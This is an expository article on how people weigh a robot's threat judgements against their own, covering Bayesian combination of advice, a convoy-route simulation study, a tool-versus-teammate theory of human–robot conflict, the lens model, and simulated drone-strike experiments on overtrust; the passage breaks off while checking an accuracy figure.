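# Human trust in a robot's threat judgements under conflicting evidence and reversed feedback

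## How a person can combine their own judgement with a robot's

Researchers of trust in automation study when people act on a machine's judgement, when they overrule it, and whether they do either at the right moments. In studies of threat detection, a person works with a robot or a decision aid (software that recommends an answer and leaves the choice to the person) and has to decide whether something dangerous is present. These studies cover security patrols, building searches and military surveillance, nearly always in simulation. The person relies on sight and memory while the machine uses sensors and software, and their answers often differ.

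Suppose a guard and a wheeled robot stop at the door of a dark warehouse. The guard sees a shape behind some crates and thinks, without much confidence, that somebody is hiding there. The robot, which has a thermal camera, displays the word "safe". The guard now has to decide on an answer, how sure of it they are, and how seriously to take the robot at the next warehouse. Experiments measure these three judgements separately, so each needs its own term.

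### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition much later work adopts, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers mostly measure it with ratings after each decision or a questionnaire at the end. Reliance means acting on the machine's judgement, whatever the person says about it. A guard who calls the robot useless but walks away because its screen showed "safe" has relied on it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours behavioural definitions of this kind because they require no assumptions about the psychological cause. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people's trust ratings predicted their choices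 poorly. Some researchers use "reliance" more narrowly, for doing nothing when an alarm stays silent, and call the response to an alarm that sounds "compliance". The broad sense covers both.

Confidence is how sure a person is that one particular judgement is correct, whether their own or the machine's. Reliability is the share of the machine's judgements that are correct. A false alarm is a report of a threat that is absent, and a miss is a failure to report one that is present. If one warehouse in ten holds an intruder, a robot that always reports "safe" has a reliability of 90% but misses every intruder. Many studies therefore give both the hit rate (the share of real threats that the machine reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of safe places that it reports as threats). The base rate is how often threats actually occur. Overtrust means trusting or relying on a machine more than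 its reliability warrants.

### The usual trial

Most of the experiments follow a sequence called the judge–advisor system. The participant gives an answer, rates their confidence in it, sees the machine's advice, and answers again. In some studies they then learn the correct answer. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, ran the full sequence with 75 people. Each participant studied 150 pictures and then, 40 times, had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. They chose one, marked their confidence on a scale from guessing to certainty, read a suggestion of "left" or "right" from an image-recognition algorithm, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and, because there were only two options, could tell whether the algorithm had been right too. Finally, they rated their trust in the algorithm.

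Other studies drop or alter a step. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated drone strikes and never told participants the correct answers. *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, a study of yes-or-no decisions, showed advice only when it differed from the participant's first decision, so participants could not gain confidence from seeing the machine agree.

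Holbrook and colleagues use the word "feedback" for the robot's advice, which is its stated judgement, such as "threat" or "safe", given before the final decision. Yang and colleagues use it for outcome feedback, which shows after the decision whether an answer was correct. A reader who misses this difference could wrongly conclude that participants in the drone simulation learned how well they were doing, when the experimenters withheld that information.

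Love and colleagues asked people to estimate a quantity (the proportion of blue and orange in a field of dots), which lets a person move part of the way towards the advice. If the first answer is A, the recommendation R and the second answer B, the weight of advice is (B − A) / (R − A). It is 0 for someone who keeps their first answer and 1 for someone who adopts the recommendation. Earlier studies of this kind typically report an average of about 0.3, although a person who ignores the advice seven times in ten and fully adopts it the other three would have the same average. When the only answers are "threat" and "safe", a partial change of mind can show up only in the confidence rating, so experiments on threat judgements usually collect one rating before the advice and one after.

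### Bayes' rule for two judgements

How far should the guard's confidence move? Bayes' rule gives the answer for an ideal observer, meaning a calculated reasoner who uses all the evidence correctly. It is easiest to handle in odds. A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 75 to 25, or 3. The rule multiplies the odds of a threat before any judgement by one factor for each judgement:

odds of a threat afterwards = odds from the base rate × factor for the person × factor for the robot

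Each factor is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that judgement is when a threat is present than when none is. Multiplying the factors assumes independence, meaning that for a given true state of the warehouse, an error by the guard doesn't change the probability of an error by the robot.

Let threats and safe places be equally common, so that the first term is 1 and drops out. Let p be the probability that the person's first answer is right, and r the robot's reliability, the same for threats as for safe places. When the two disagree,

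odds that the first answer is right = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r

Suppose the guard is 55% sure there is an intruder and believes the robot is 75% reliable. The guard's odds are 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22. The robot's disagreement multiplies those odds by 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, which leaves 0.41, a probability of about 29%. Counting cases gives the same result. In 400 such warehouses, the guard is right in 220 and wrong in 180. The robot disagrees in a quarter of the 220, which is 55 cases, and in three quarters of the 180, which is 135. The guard is therefore right in 55 of the 190 disagreements. If the robot had agreed, the odds would have tripled and the guard could have been 79% sure, more than the guard's 55% or the robot's 75%.

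If a guard is 72% sure and the robot is only guessing, the guard should stay at 72%. The robot's reliability is 50%, so the factor is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and multiplying the guard's odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on pooling the verdicts of several AI judges, gives the general rule that each judge adds or subtracts, on a logarithmic scale, an amount that depends on its accuracy. A judge with an accuracy of 50% gets zero weight.

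The figures 55 and 72 come from the first of Holbrook and colleagues' two experiments, in which participants rated their initial confidence at 55 out of 100 on average and gave the correct first answer in 72% of trials. The robot's advice was random, and the 75% only illustrates what a participant might have believed about it. Someone who holds that belief and drops to 29% has reasoned correctly from a false premise, while someone who drops to 29% knowing that the robot guesses has made a mistake in combining the two judgements. An observer sees the same drop in both cases, and much of the argument over whether people "overtrust" machines is about which of the two is happening.

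### When to switch

A person who wants to be right as often as possible should give up their first answer once its odds fall below 1. By the formula above, that happens when p / (1 − p) < r / (1 − r). Because x / (1 − x) increases with x, this reduces to p < r. The person should therefore switch when the robot's reliability, r, exceeds their own confidence, p, and otherwise keep the first answer.

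*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking using p(1 − r), the share of cases in which the person is right and the machine is wrong, and (1 − p)r, the share in which the machine is right and the person is wrong. These can be used to calculate how much accuracy a person loses by deferring to a robot when they shouldn't. If a guard is right 72% of the time and the robot is guessing, only the guard is right in 36% of cases and only the robot is right in 14%. A guard who switches to the robot's answer at every disagreement loses the 36 points and gains the 14, so overall accuracy falls from 72% to 50%, the same as the robot's.

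Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive a more detailed rule for machines that attach a confidence score to each answer. The person should compare their own confidence with the chance that this particular answer is right, given its score. The machine's average reliability can mislead. Suppose a robot is right in 90% of the reports it marks as sure and 50% of those it marks as unsure, with equal numbers of each. A guard who is always 60% likely to be right does best to follow the sure reports and rely on their own judgement for the rest. The guard is then right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for always following the robot. Li and Steyvers show that, for this reason, a less accurate machine can sometimes be the more useful partner. Many of the robots in the threat experiments give a verdict without a score, so the person can only compare their own confidence with a general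 impression of the robot's reliability.

The derivation also assumes that the person's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers held with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Li and Steyvers state this assumption, but it is a strong one for the ratings that experiments collect. The scale in the drone simulation ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a mark at 55 need not mean a 55% chance of being right. Participants' accuracy of 72% suggests that it did not. If so, a participant who treated that mark as a probability would switch too readily.

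Shared errors affect how much a guard's confidence should change after a disagreement more than whether the guard should switch to the robot's answer. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, find that people and machines gain from pooling their answers when their confidence is informative and they make different errors. A guard therefore gains less from a robot whose camera is fooled by the same shadows. But when they disagree and only two answers are possible, exactly one of them is right, and the guard should still choose the answer of whichever is right more often in such cases. Suppose the guard is right in 55% of cases and the robot in 75%. If their errors were independent, both would be right in about 41% of cases, and a disagreement should lower the guard's confidence in their own answer to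 about 29%. If both are instead right in 50% of cases, the guard alone is right in 5% and the robot alone in 25%, so a disagreement should lower that confidence to about 17%.

People may not follow any such rule, but they do at least rely on a machine more when they are less confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted an AI's differing answer in 81.8% of cases when their own confidence was at the lowest of five levels and in 35.9% when it was at the highest, though the analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people. The "confidence versus trust" hypothesis, a psychological theory similar to the switching rule, holds that people use a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested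 it on 80 students who sorted faulty products from sound ones with an aid that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Students rated their trust in the better aid about as high as their confidence in themselves and used it too little. They trusted the worse aid less than themselves but still followed it to some extent, which brought their performance below its unaided level. Prior confidence did not predict how much they used either aid. Two ratings on five-point scales are only a rough substitute for two probabilities, but the result is evidence against the idea that people simply compare the two and pick the higher.

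Love and colleagues found that most of their 89 participants moved towards the machine's estimate by a roughly constant fraction of the distance, however far away it was. In the first worked example, an even average of the guard's 55% and the 25% implied by the robot's report would be 40%, while Bayes' rule gives 29%. Both lead to the same decision, because an even average also falls below one half exactly when r exceeds p, but someone who averages remains too sure of their first answer. When the robot agrees, averaging gives 65% and Bayes' rule gives 79%. The participants estimated colours rather than probabilities, so this is only a guess at how a guard would combine the two probabilities.

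### Why the base rate matters

So far threats have been as common as safe places, but a robot's threat reports are less reliable when threats are rarer. Suppose a robot has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and it checks 1,000 places. If 100 of them hold a threat, it reports 90 of the threats and raises 90 false alarms at the 900 safe places, so only half of its threat reports are right. If 500 hold a threat, it reports 450 of them and raises 50 false alarms, so 90% of its threat reports are right. In both cases a threat report multiplies the odds of a threat by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, and even odds into 9 to 1. "Safe" reports are more reliable when threats are rarer. With 100 threats in 1,000 places, 810 of the robot's 820 "safe" reports are right, or almost 99%.

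The base rate can also reverse the decision. Suppose the guard is right 75% of the time, for threats and safe places alike. The guard sees nothing wrong, but this robot reports a threat. The guard's judgement multiplies the odds that the place is safe by 3, and the robot's report divides them by 9. If half of all places hold threats, the odds start at 1 and fall to 1/3. The place then has a 25% chance of being safe, and the guard should switch. If one place in ten holds a threat, the odds start at 9 and fall to 3, so the place is still 75% likely to be safe.

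The switching rule still holds in this case, provided that the guard's confidence already takes the base rate into account. In the low-threat setting, the guard should be about 96% sure after looking, which exceeds the robot's 90%. Comparing that 96% with the 50% of threat reports that turn out right would count the base rate twice and undervalue the robot, because the 96% already reflects the rarity of threats.

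A person may also have aims other than being right most often, because a missed intruder can do far more harm than a needless search. For a general choice between two options, *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) replaces the simple rule's threshold of 1 with the ratio of the harms from the two possible errors. Here, the odds of an intruder must exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The guard above, with odds of 1 to 3 that an intruder is present, should therefore search the warehouse if a miss is more than three times as harmful as a false alarm. Someone who follows a robot's threat report against their own better judgement may be careful rather than overtrusting.

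### Three questions for every experiment

The robot's report may contradict the participant's first answer, the visible scene, a second machine, or a truth that comes out later, and each of these gives the participant different evidence about the robot. It also matters whether the experimenter revealed the truth. If not, the participant had no direct way to learn r, and it makes little sense to fault them for not knowing it. Finally, a study may measure trust, confidence or reliance. A fall in rated trust after a disagreement does not by itself mean that anyone stopped following the robot, and a person who follows it may feel no surer afterwards.

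## When the robot's report contradicts the visible scene

The guard in the warehouse could see only a vague shape. On a street in daylight, a person can see much more, but a robot may still report a threat where people are waiting quietly for a bus, or "safe" where there is smoke and an angry crowd. The robot may have sensed something that nobody can see, or it may be wrong.

In 2022, a team based at the University of Central Florida published an experiment on robot reports that contradict the visible scene. Some of its members later proposed a theory of how people and robots disagree, and *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) sets it out at length.

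### Twenty-four stops on a convoy route

The 118 participants, all psychology students, played a soldier who travels with a robot ahead of a motorcade to check the route for possible attacks. They moved through a 3D graphical town from the soldier's viewpoint and stopped at 24 places. They never saw the robot. At each stop they watched the scene for about 20 seconds, and then a text message from the robot appeared over part of the screen, giving its judgement ("safe" or "threat") and the reason for it. Before answering, they could replay the scene up to three times without the message.

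The researchers built the scenes with three levels of visible danger. Low-danger scenes had new buildings, one suspicious object and one person in three who seemed angry. Medium-danger scenes had dirty, slightly run-down buildings, two suspicious objects such as an abandoned duffel bag, and one or two people making angry gestures. High-danger scenes had broken or boarded windows, more suspicious objects, fire or smoke, and people who looked ready to riot. Colleagues outside the project confirmed the levels.

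The researchers also scripted the robot's reports, in these numbers:

| Robot's report | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7 scenes | 4 scenes | 1 scene |
| Threat | 1 scene | 4 scenes | 7 scenes |

In the 16 scenes with low or high danger, the robot's report therefore matched how the place looked 14 times and contradicted it twice. The researchers considered using equal numbers of "safe" and "threat" reports at every danger level, but decided against it because they expected participants to quickly lose trust in such a robot.

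Half the participants read explanations based on physics, such as a thermal reading that suggested a fire or an X-ray image of something shaped like a weapon. The other half read psychological explanations, in which the robot inferred stress or aggression from facial temperature, breathing or tone of voice. The scenes and verdicts were the same for both groups.

After each message, participants rated how threatening the scene was, how anxious they felt, and how psychological the robot's assessment was. They then rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the assessment was correct and how likely they would be to act on the robot's recommendations. They never learned whether the robot had been right. The researchers called the average of the last two ratings "trust". The first measures confidence in the robot's assessment, while the second is a person's prediction of their own reliance, but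 the two were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94 across participants.

### Trust followed the fit between report and scene

Trust averaged about 4 out of 5 when the robot reported "safe" in a low-danger scene or "threat" in a high-danger one. It fell to about 2.5 when the report contradicted the scene. The drop was similar whether the robot reported "threat" in a quiet street or "safe" in a riotous one. Overall, participants trusted "threat" and "safe" reports about equally. Their trust depended on whether the report matched the scene, a statistical interaction between the two.

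The interaction was very large by the standards of psychology (F = 231.82, partial eta squared = 0.670). It accounted for 67% of the variation that remained after setting aside the other effects in the analysis, while the danger level by itself accounted for about 5%.

A rating of 2.5 is a little below the midpoint of the scale and well above its lowest point. The researchers took this as a sign that participants did not completely dismiss the robot when it contradicted the scene. That reading is reasonable, but the 2.5 comes from only two scenes, one for each kind of contradiction. The statistical test supports generalising to similar students, but not to other contradictory scenes. Ratings fell in both scenes and the gap was wide, so the direction of the effect is probably right, though its exact size is much less certain.

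The group that read psychological explanations trusted the robot about as much as the group that read physical ones. The researchers had expected less trust in a robot that claims to read minds, because people in their earlier study, which used written scenarios, had trusted physical judgements more. But the participants may not have seen much difference between the two kinds of explanation. When asked how psychological the robot's assessments were, the psychological group gave an average rating of 3.24 out of 5, and the physical group gave 2.81.

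The kind of explanation made a small difference (partial eta squared 0.029) in one scene, the only low-danger one in which the robot reported a threat. It showed seven people near a bus stop outside some office buildings. In the physics version, the robot said its X-ray camera had detected a weapon and several unknown objects. In the psychological version, it said it had analysed voices the participant couldn't hear and found the speech agitated and disorganised. Trust was low in both versions but higher for the X-ray. Participants may have found a concealed weapon easier to believe in than agitation they couldn't hear, or the difference may have come from something peculiar to these two messages. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell which from one scene.

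### Whether participants reasoned as Bayesians

The researchers concluded that the ratings were consistent with people acting as Bayesian decision makers. They argued that broken windows and angry crowds help a person estimate how common threats are in such a place, as a police officer might in a high-crime district, and that a sensible person combines this estimate with the robot's report.

Bayes' rule does predict the direction of the result. If a person who judges a scene by its appearance is right 80% of the time and believes the robot is right 75% of the time, the calculation used for the guard in the warehouse gives a 92% chance that a report fitting the scene is right and a 43% chance that a report contradicting it is right. Anyone who thinks appearances are right more than half the time should put more trust in the report that fits the scene.

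But almost any other way of reasoning predicts the same thing. Suppose a rating of 1 means a 0% chance that the robot is right and a rating of 5 means 100%. The two averages, 4 and 2.5, then stand for 75% and 37.5%. Someone who follows Bayes' rule would give exactly these answers if they put p at about 69% and r at about 57%. So would someone who takes the midpoint between what the scene suggests about the report and their general opinion of the robot, if they put p at 87.5% and r at 62.5%. Even someone who gives the robot no weight and judges its report only against their own opinion would come close, answering 75% and 25% (4 and 2 on the scale) if they put p at 75%.

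To tell these people apart, an experimenter has to know p and r from some other source, and this experiment supplied neither. Participants rated the threat only after reading the robot's message, so their ratings (on average 1.55, 2.61 and 3.54 for low, medium and high danger) reflect both how the scene looked and a report that usually agreed with it. The scenes also had no true answer, so the robot had no real reliability for participants to estimate. The researchers acknowledged that they could not define the best level of trust, and suggested that a properly Bayesian experiment would have to tell participants how common threats were and how well the robot performed.

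The robot rarely contradicted the scene, which also makes the ratings harder to interpret. In most presentation orders, participants had already seen the robot agree with several scenes by the time it contradicted one. An ideal observer might take that agreement as evidence that the robot was good and so become more willing to believe it when it disagreed. But people may also have reacted strongly to a contradiction because its rarity made it conspicuous. A rating of about 2.5 could be the net result of both effects. The design can't separate them because it never varied how often the robot contradicted the scene.

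There is also some evidence that participants did not weigh consequences as good decision makers would. A soldier who is only 40% sure that a robot is right about a bomb should still act on its warning, because missing a bomb is so dangerous. The same soldier should be slow to act on a "safe" report at a riot, even when fairly confident in it. Willingness to act should therefore be higher than confidence in the first of these contradictory scenes and lower in the second. Instead, participants gave slightly higher ratings for confidence (3.51) than for willingness to act (3.44), and the researchers found no sign that this gap changed with the danger level or the robot's report. However, the participants were students in front of a screen, and the robot's errors harmed nobody, so their ratings of what they would do may simply repeat their ratings of what they believed.

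The experiment shows that people don't automatically defer to a robot's threat report when it conflicts with what they see, but the data don't establish whether they give the report the right weight.

### Which attitudes went with trust

Before the simulation, participants filled in several questionnaires about machines. One measured all-or-none beliefs about automation, roughly that a machine either works perfectly or is useless. Another measured how willing they were to rely on a robot partner, and a third measured dislike of robots, including discomfort at the thought of working with them.

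The Robot Threat Assessment scale was made for this setting and consists of 20 short written scenarios in which a robot helps somebody investigate a possible danger. Ten involve physical judgements, such as detecting traces of explosives or finding people inside a building by their heat, and ten involve psychological judgements, such as recognising aggression in a face or anxiety in a voice. For each scenario, people rate how far the robot is making a psychological judgement, how confident they are that it is correct, and how likely they would be to act on it.

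The correlations between these attitudes and average trust in the simulation differed between the two groups. With 59 people in each group, a correlation must be above about 0.26 or below about −0.26 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Attitude, measured beforehand | Physics explanations | Psychological explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-none belief about automation | −0.41 | −0.14 |
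| Intention to rely on a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Confidence in robots' physical judgements | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Confidence in robots' psychological judgements | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Dislike of interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |

People's existing opinions of robots predicted their trust fairly well when the robot gave psychological explanations. When it gave physical explanations, most of those opinions did not predict trust, and the best predictor was the belief that machines should be perfect.

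Only part of this pattern matched the researchers' hypotheses. They had expected the intention to rely on robots, and confidence in robots' physical judgements, to predict trust mainly in the physics group, but the opposite happened. The difference between −0.41 and −0.14 for all-or-none beliefs could be due to chance with groups of this size. When the researchers put the main attitudes into one regression, all-or-none beliefs and dislike of interacting with robots predicted lower trust in both groups. Only the psychological half of the Robot Threat Assessment scale had a clearly different relationship with trust in the two groups. The researchers ran many of these comparisons, and I expect a few of the weaker results to disappear in a repeat.

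The correlations use each person's average trust over all 24 scenes, so they don't show whether people who like robots lose less trust when a report contradicts the scene. They do suggest that emotion was not the main reason attitudes and trust were linked. In the group with psychological explanations, people who disliked robots tended to be more anxious, but attitudes predicted trust about as well after the researchers controlled for anxiety and perceived threat.

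### Tools and teammates

The researchers explained the difference between the groups in terms of mental models, the simplified pictures people use to understand and predict a system. A person may see a robot as an advanced tool, like a very good metal detector, or as a teammate with intentions and a point of view. The physical explanations were meant to encourage people to see the robot as a tool, and the psychological ones to see it as a teammate.

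Matthews and colleagues use this distinction to theorize about how people interpret disagreements with a robot. Someone who pictures the robot as a tool treats a disagreement as a technical problem. At the bus stop, they would wonder whether the X-ray camera had mistaken an umbrella for a rifle, or whether the software gives too much weight to metal objects. Someone who pictures it as a teammate looks for a story that explains the disagreement, and may decide that the robot is suspicious of harmless people, ignores what its human teammate says, or wants to take charge.

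The theory links each picture to a style of reasoning. A phishing email illustrates the technical style because a missing signature, bad grammar and a forged address each raise the probability of fraud, and an algorithm can add them up. A parole hearing illustrates the narrative style because the board imagines the prisoner's life after release. People who disagree about the email can compare how much importance they give to bad grammar, but board members with different stories about the prisoner usually can't compromise, and one of them has to accept that the other's story fits the evidence better.

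| | Robot as advanced tool | Robot as humanlike teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Formal or quantitative | Narrative |
| Subject of the conflict | Data, methods and their settings | Motives, roles, status and the relationship |
| Trust needed for compromise | Trust in the robot's performance | Trust in its performance and in its good intentions |
| Route to compromise | Analysis of the evidence | Conversation that takes the other side's perspective |

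Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, in *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise*, present the same division in a shorter conference paper.

The 2022 results give the theory mixed support. In its favour, seeing the robot as making psychological judgements correlated with trusting it when it gave psychological explanations (0.50), but hardly at all when it gave physical ones (0.09). However, people who found the robot's account of itself convincing would probably both describe the robot as psychological and trust it, whatever picture of it they had in mind. Trust also fell by about the same amount in both groups when the report contradicted the scene, which is when the theory is supposed to apply. Defenders of the theory could reply that a one-line text message leaves little room for a dispute.

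In a later experiment, reported in *Compromise in Human-Robot Collaboration for Threat Assessment* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2024), 87 people judged urban scenes with a robot that disagreed with them in most cases. Some participants could question the robot in a scripted dialogue, in which it justified its evaluation. Some also heard its "inner speech", a spoken account of how it reached its answer. Those in the control conditions received a single message about how the robot worked or a statement of its good intentions. Participants were willing to compromise, especially when the robot reported a threat in a scene that looked safe. The researchers expected dialogue and inner speech to increase trust and compromise, but trust and compromise both fell.

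The theory's explanation is that conversation made the robot seem like a person, so when it kept contradicting participants and arguing, they saw an obstructive colleague rather than a tool giving a strange reading. This is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result. A simpler explanation is that participants asked for the robot's reasons and found them weak, which is a good technical reason to trust it less. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring trust in the robot's competence and trust in its intentions separately, and Matthews and colleagues say that no standard scale yet does this well. They also cite studies in which inner speech helped, though these involved physical robots that cooperated with people.

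Willingness to compromise over a hidden threat makes sense for someone who fears a missed attack more than a wasted search, or who reasons that a quiet street proves little about what is in a bag. The 2022 experiment found no comparable asymmetry in rated trust, but the two studies asked different questions. A person may raise their estimate of a threat as a precaution without trusting the robot more.

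The proposal is still loose as a theory. It allows either picture of the robot to go with high or low trust, depending on whether the person's attitude to the robot is positive or negative. It also allows a technical disagreement to become personal, or the reverse, and the same person to switch between pictures. Nearly any single result would therefore fit it. The proposal is presented as preliminary, along with tests that could count against it. For instance, people who picture the robot as a teammate should also use more narrative reasoning and have more personal conflicts, and inducing the teammate picture in an experiment should increase narrative reasoning. If these things turned out to be unrelated, the division into two kinds of conflict would be wrong.

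### The lens model

For technical disagreements, the theory uses the lens model, an older and more exact tool. It is based on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's comparison of judgement to looking through a lens. A person cannot see what they want to know, such as whether there is an attacker in a street, so they have to infer it from visible cues. The lens model compares how each cue is really connected with the threat and how much weight the person gives it.

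It works just as well for comparing two judges with each other. The analyst takes a large number of scenes, records the cues in each, and fits a formula to each judge's ratings that predicts them as a weighted sum of the cues. Disagreement then has two possible sources. The judges may weight the cues differently, or at least one of them may apply their own weights inconsistently. The lens model equation combines the two:

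correlation between the judges = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²)

R₁ and R₂ are the two judges' consistencies, the correlations between each judge's ratings and their own formula's predictions. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between the residuals, the parts of the ratings that the formulas miss. C would be above zero if, for example, both judges reacted to a cue that the analyst forgot to record.

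Suppose a person and a robot both judge threat from two unrelated cues, visible disorder in the street and a reading from the robot's sensors. Both cues are standardised (average 0, standard deviation 1). The person gives disorder a weight of 0.8 and the sensor reading 0.2, and the robot does the reverse. In a street with high disorder (+1) and a low sensor reading (−1), the person's threat score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the robot's is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The person sees a threat and the robot reports "safe", although they agree on the value of both cues. When both cues are +1, both scores are 1 and the judgements match.

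To find the matching index, multiply the two judges' weights for each cue and add the results, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Then divide by the spread of the two sets of predictions multiplied together. Each spread is √(0.8² + 0.2²), or √0.68, so the divisor is 0.68 and G is 0.47. If the person's consistency is 0.9, the robot's is 1.0 and the residuals are unrelated, the correlation between their judgements is 0.47 × 0.9 × 1.0, or about 0.42. (The last part of the equation would vanish here in any case, because a perfectly consistent robot has no residuals.)

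If the ratings follow a bell curve and the person and the robot each call the upper half of the scale "threat", a correlation of 0.42 means that they give the same verdict in about 64% of scenes. Making the person perfectly consistent would raise this only to about 66%, so telling them to concentrate harder would do little. Giving the person the robot's weights, while leaving their consistency at 0.9, would raise agreement to about 86%. Most of the disagreement in this example therefore comes from the weights. Even with the same weights, the person would still contradict the robot in about one scene in seven, because they apply them a little unevenly.

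An analyst who has found the source of a disagreement can show each side how the other weights the cues, which researchers call cognitive feedback. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the two might then compromise by averaging their weights. Whether this would improve their judgements depends on the true weights. Suppose disorder and sensor readings are equally informative, and the best possible formula would correlate with the real level of threat at 0.8. The same equation, with the real level of threat in place of one judge, gives a correlation of about 0.62 for the person's judgements and 0.69 for the robot's. Equal weights, used consistently, would reach 0.8, so a compromise would be more accurate than either.

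Suppose instead that the person's weights were correct. The person would score 0.72 and the robot only 0.38, and the team would score 0.69 by compromising, slightly worse than the person alone. The two judges disagree just as much in both cases, so the correlation of 0.42 between them doesn't show which policy is better.

The 2022 simulation can't provide the numbers that the lens model needs. Its run-down buildings, suspicious objects and angry people all increased together with the danger level, so nobody could work out how much weight a participant gave to each. The robot didn't weigh these cues, because the researchers had written its verdicts in advance.

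Matthews and colleagues describe a separate task from the same research programme. Participants decided whether a human figure was a security threat, using cues in a picture and in messages from a partner, either an AI called SentinelAI or a human called Morgan. They first learned which cues were strong and which were weak. Each combination of cues had a true probability of threat, which gave the researchers the outside standard that the convoy simulation lacked.

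People weighted both kinds of cue fairly sensibly. For some cues, including signs of aggression, they gave less weight to the partner's message than to the same kind of evidence when they could see it themselves. The theory paper gives no figures for these weights, so it is unclear how much this error reduced accuracy. Underweighting a message would do the most harm in a scene like the bus stop, where nothing looks wrong and the only evidence of danger comes from the partner's sensors.

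## When the robot disagrees and the truth is never shown

The scenes on the convoy route had no correct answers, so nobody could tell whether trusting the robot helped or hurt. Holbrook and colleagues designed two experiments in which every target had a correct answer that the researchers knew but never revealed to participants. The robot's advice was random, so the researchers could count how many correct judgements people gave up to follow it.

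The researchers preregistered their predictions and target sample sizes for both experiments. In the first, 135 undergraduates took part in a laboratory for course credit. In the second, 423 American adults with an average age of 42 took part online for $4.50 each.

### Twelve simulated drone flights

Each participant controlled the missile on a drone that flew itself to 12 destinations. Some destinations held violent enemies and the others held civilian allies, and the aim was to kill the enemies without harming the allies. Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The researchers also told them that any enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing.

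Each flight followed the same steps:

1. Eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flash past, each for 0.65 seconds. Four carry a check mark, which stands for enemies, and four carry a tilde (~), which stands for allies.
2. One of the photographs comes back without its symbol and stays on the screen. The participant says whether it showed enemies or allies.
3. The participant rates their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely").
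4. The robot gives its own answer.
5. The participant answers again and gives a second confidence rating.
6. The robot comments on the second answer, and objects again if the participant has held firm against it.
7. The participant fires the missile or withdraws.

The robot introduced the task. It said that its programming let it process images of this kind, that it could make mistakes, and that the decisions were up to the participant. It also said that its software was separate from the software that displayed the photographs. In the laboratory it turned towards the photographs as if looking at them, although it could not process them. On a practice trial it always agreed with the participant.

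The robot disagreed with the participant in six of the 12 real trials, in an order the researchers had fixed without regard to the truth, so its advice was right about half the time overall. It was right less often when it disagreed, because there were only two possible answers and it could be right only if the participant was wrong. For the students, it was right in about 28% of disagreements.

### How often people gave way

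| | Experiment 1 (students) | Experiment 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept first answer after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Switched after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Confidence after agreement | up 16.0 points | up 16.1 points |
| Confidence after disagreement, if they held firm | down 9.5 points | down 8.4 points |

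The fall in accuracy applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. Almost nothing changed when it agreed, so the fall in the students' accuracy over all 12 trials was smaller, from about 72% to about 63%. The switching rates are also percentages of disagreements, not of people. In its news article *Study* (2024), UC Merced wrote that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the published averages don't show how many participants switched every time or never did.

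The decision to fire followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants acted against their first answer in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second, either firing at a target they had first called an ally or sparing one they had first called an enemy.

In both experiments, people were more likely to change their answer if they had first said "enemy" than if they had first said "ally", with odds about 1.6 times as high. The odds of reversing a decision to fire were more than twice the odds of reversing a decision not to fire. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. If so, some of the switching came from caution rather than trust in the robot.

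People also switched more when they were unsure. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence was 49 for answers they later abandoned and 66 for those they kept. In the second, the averages were 50 and 67. Switching didn't make people much more confident. Students who switched were about as confident in the new answer (48) as in the old one, and online participants who switched gained about four points.

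### An accuracy figure that does not add up

One of the accuracy figures for the second experiment conflicts with another of its results. With only two possible answers, the published percentages are enough to work out which answers people abandoned. Take 100 disagreements and let a be the number in which the first answer was right. Let x be the number of right answers that participants abandoned and y the number of wrong ones. Every wrong answer that somebody abandons becomes a right one, so

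number of switches = x + y

number right at the end = a − x + y

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2x − a, so x is half of (switches − right at the end + a).

For the students this gives x = (58.3 − 53.8 + 72.1) / 2, or 38.3. They abandoned 38.3 of their 72.1 right answers (53%) and 20 of their 27.9 wrong ones (72%). The higher rate for wrong answers is what one would expect if the students had some sense of when their memory was shaky.

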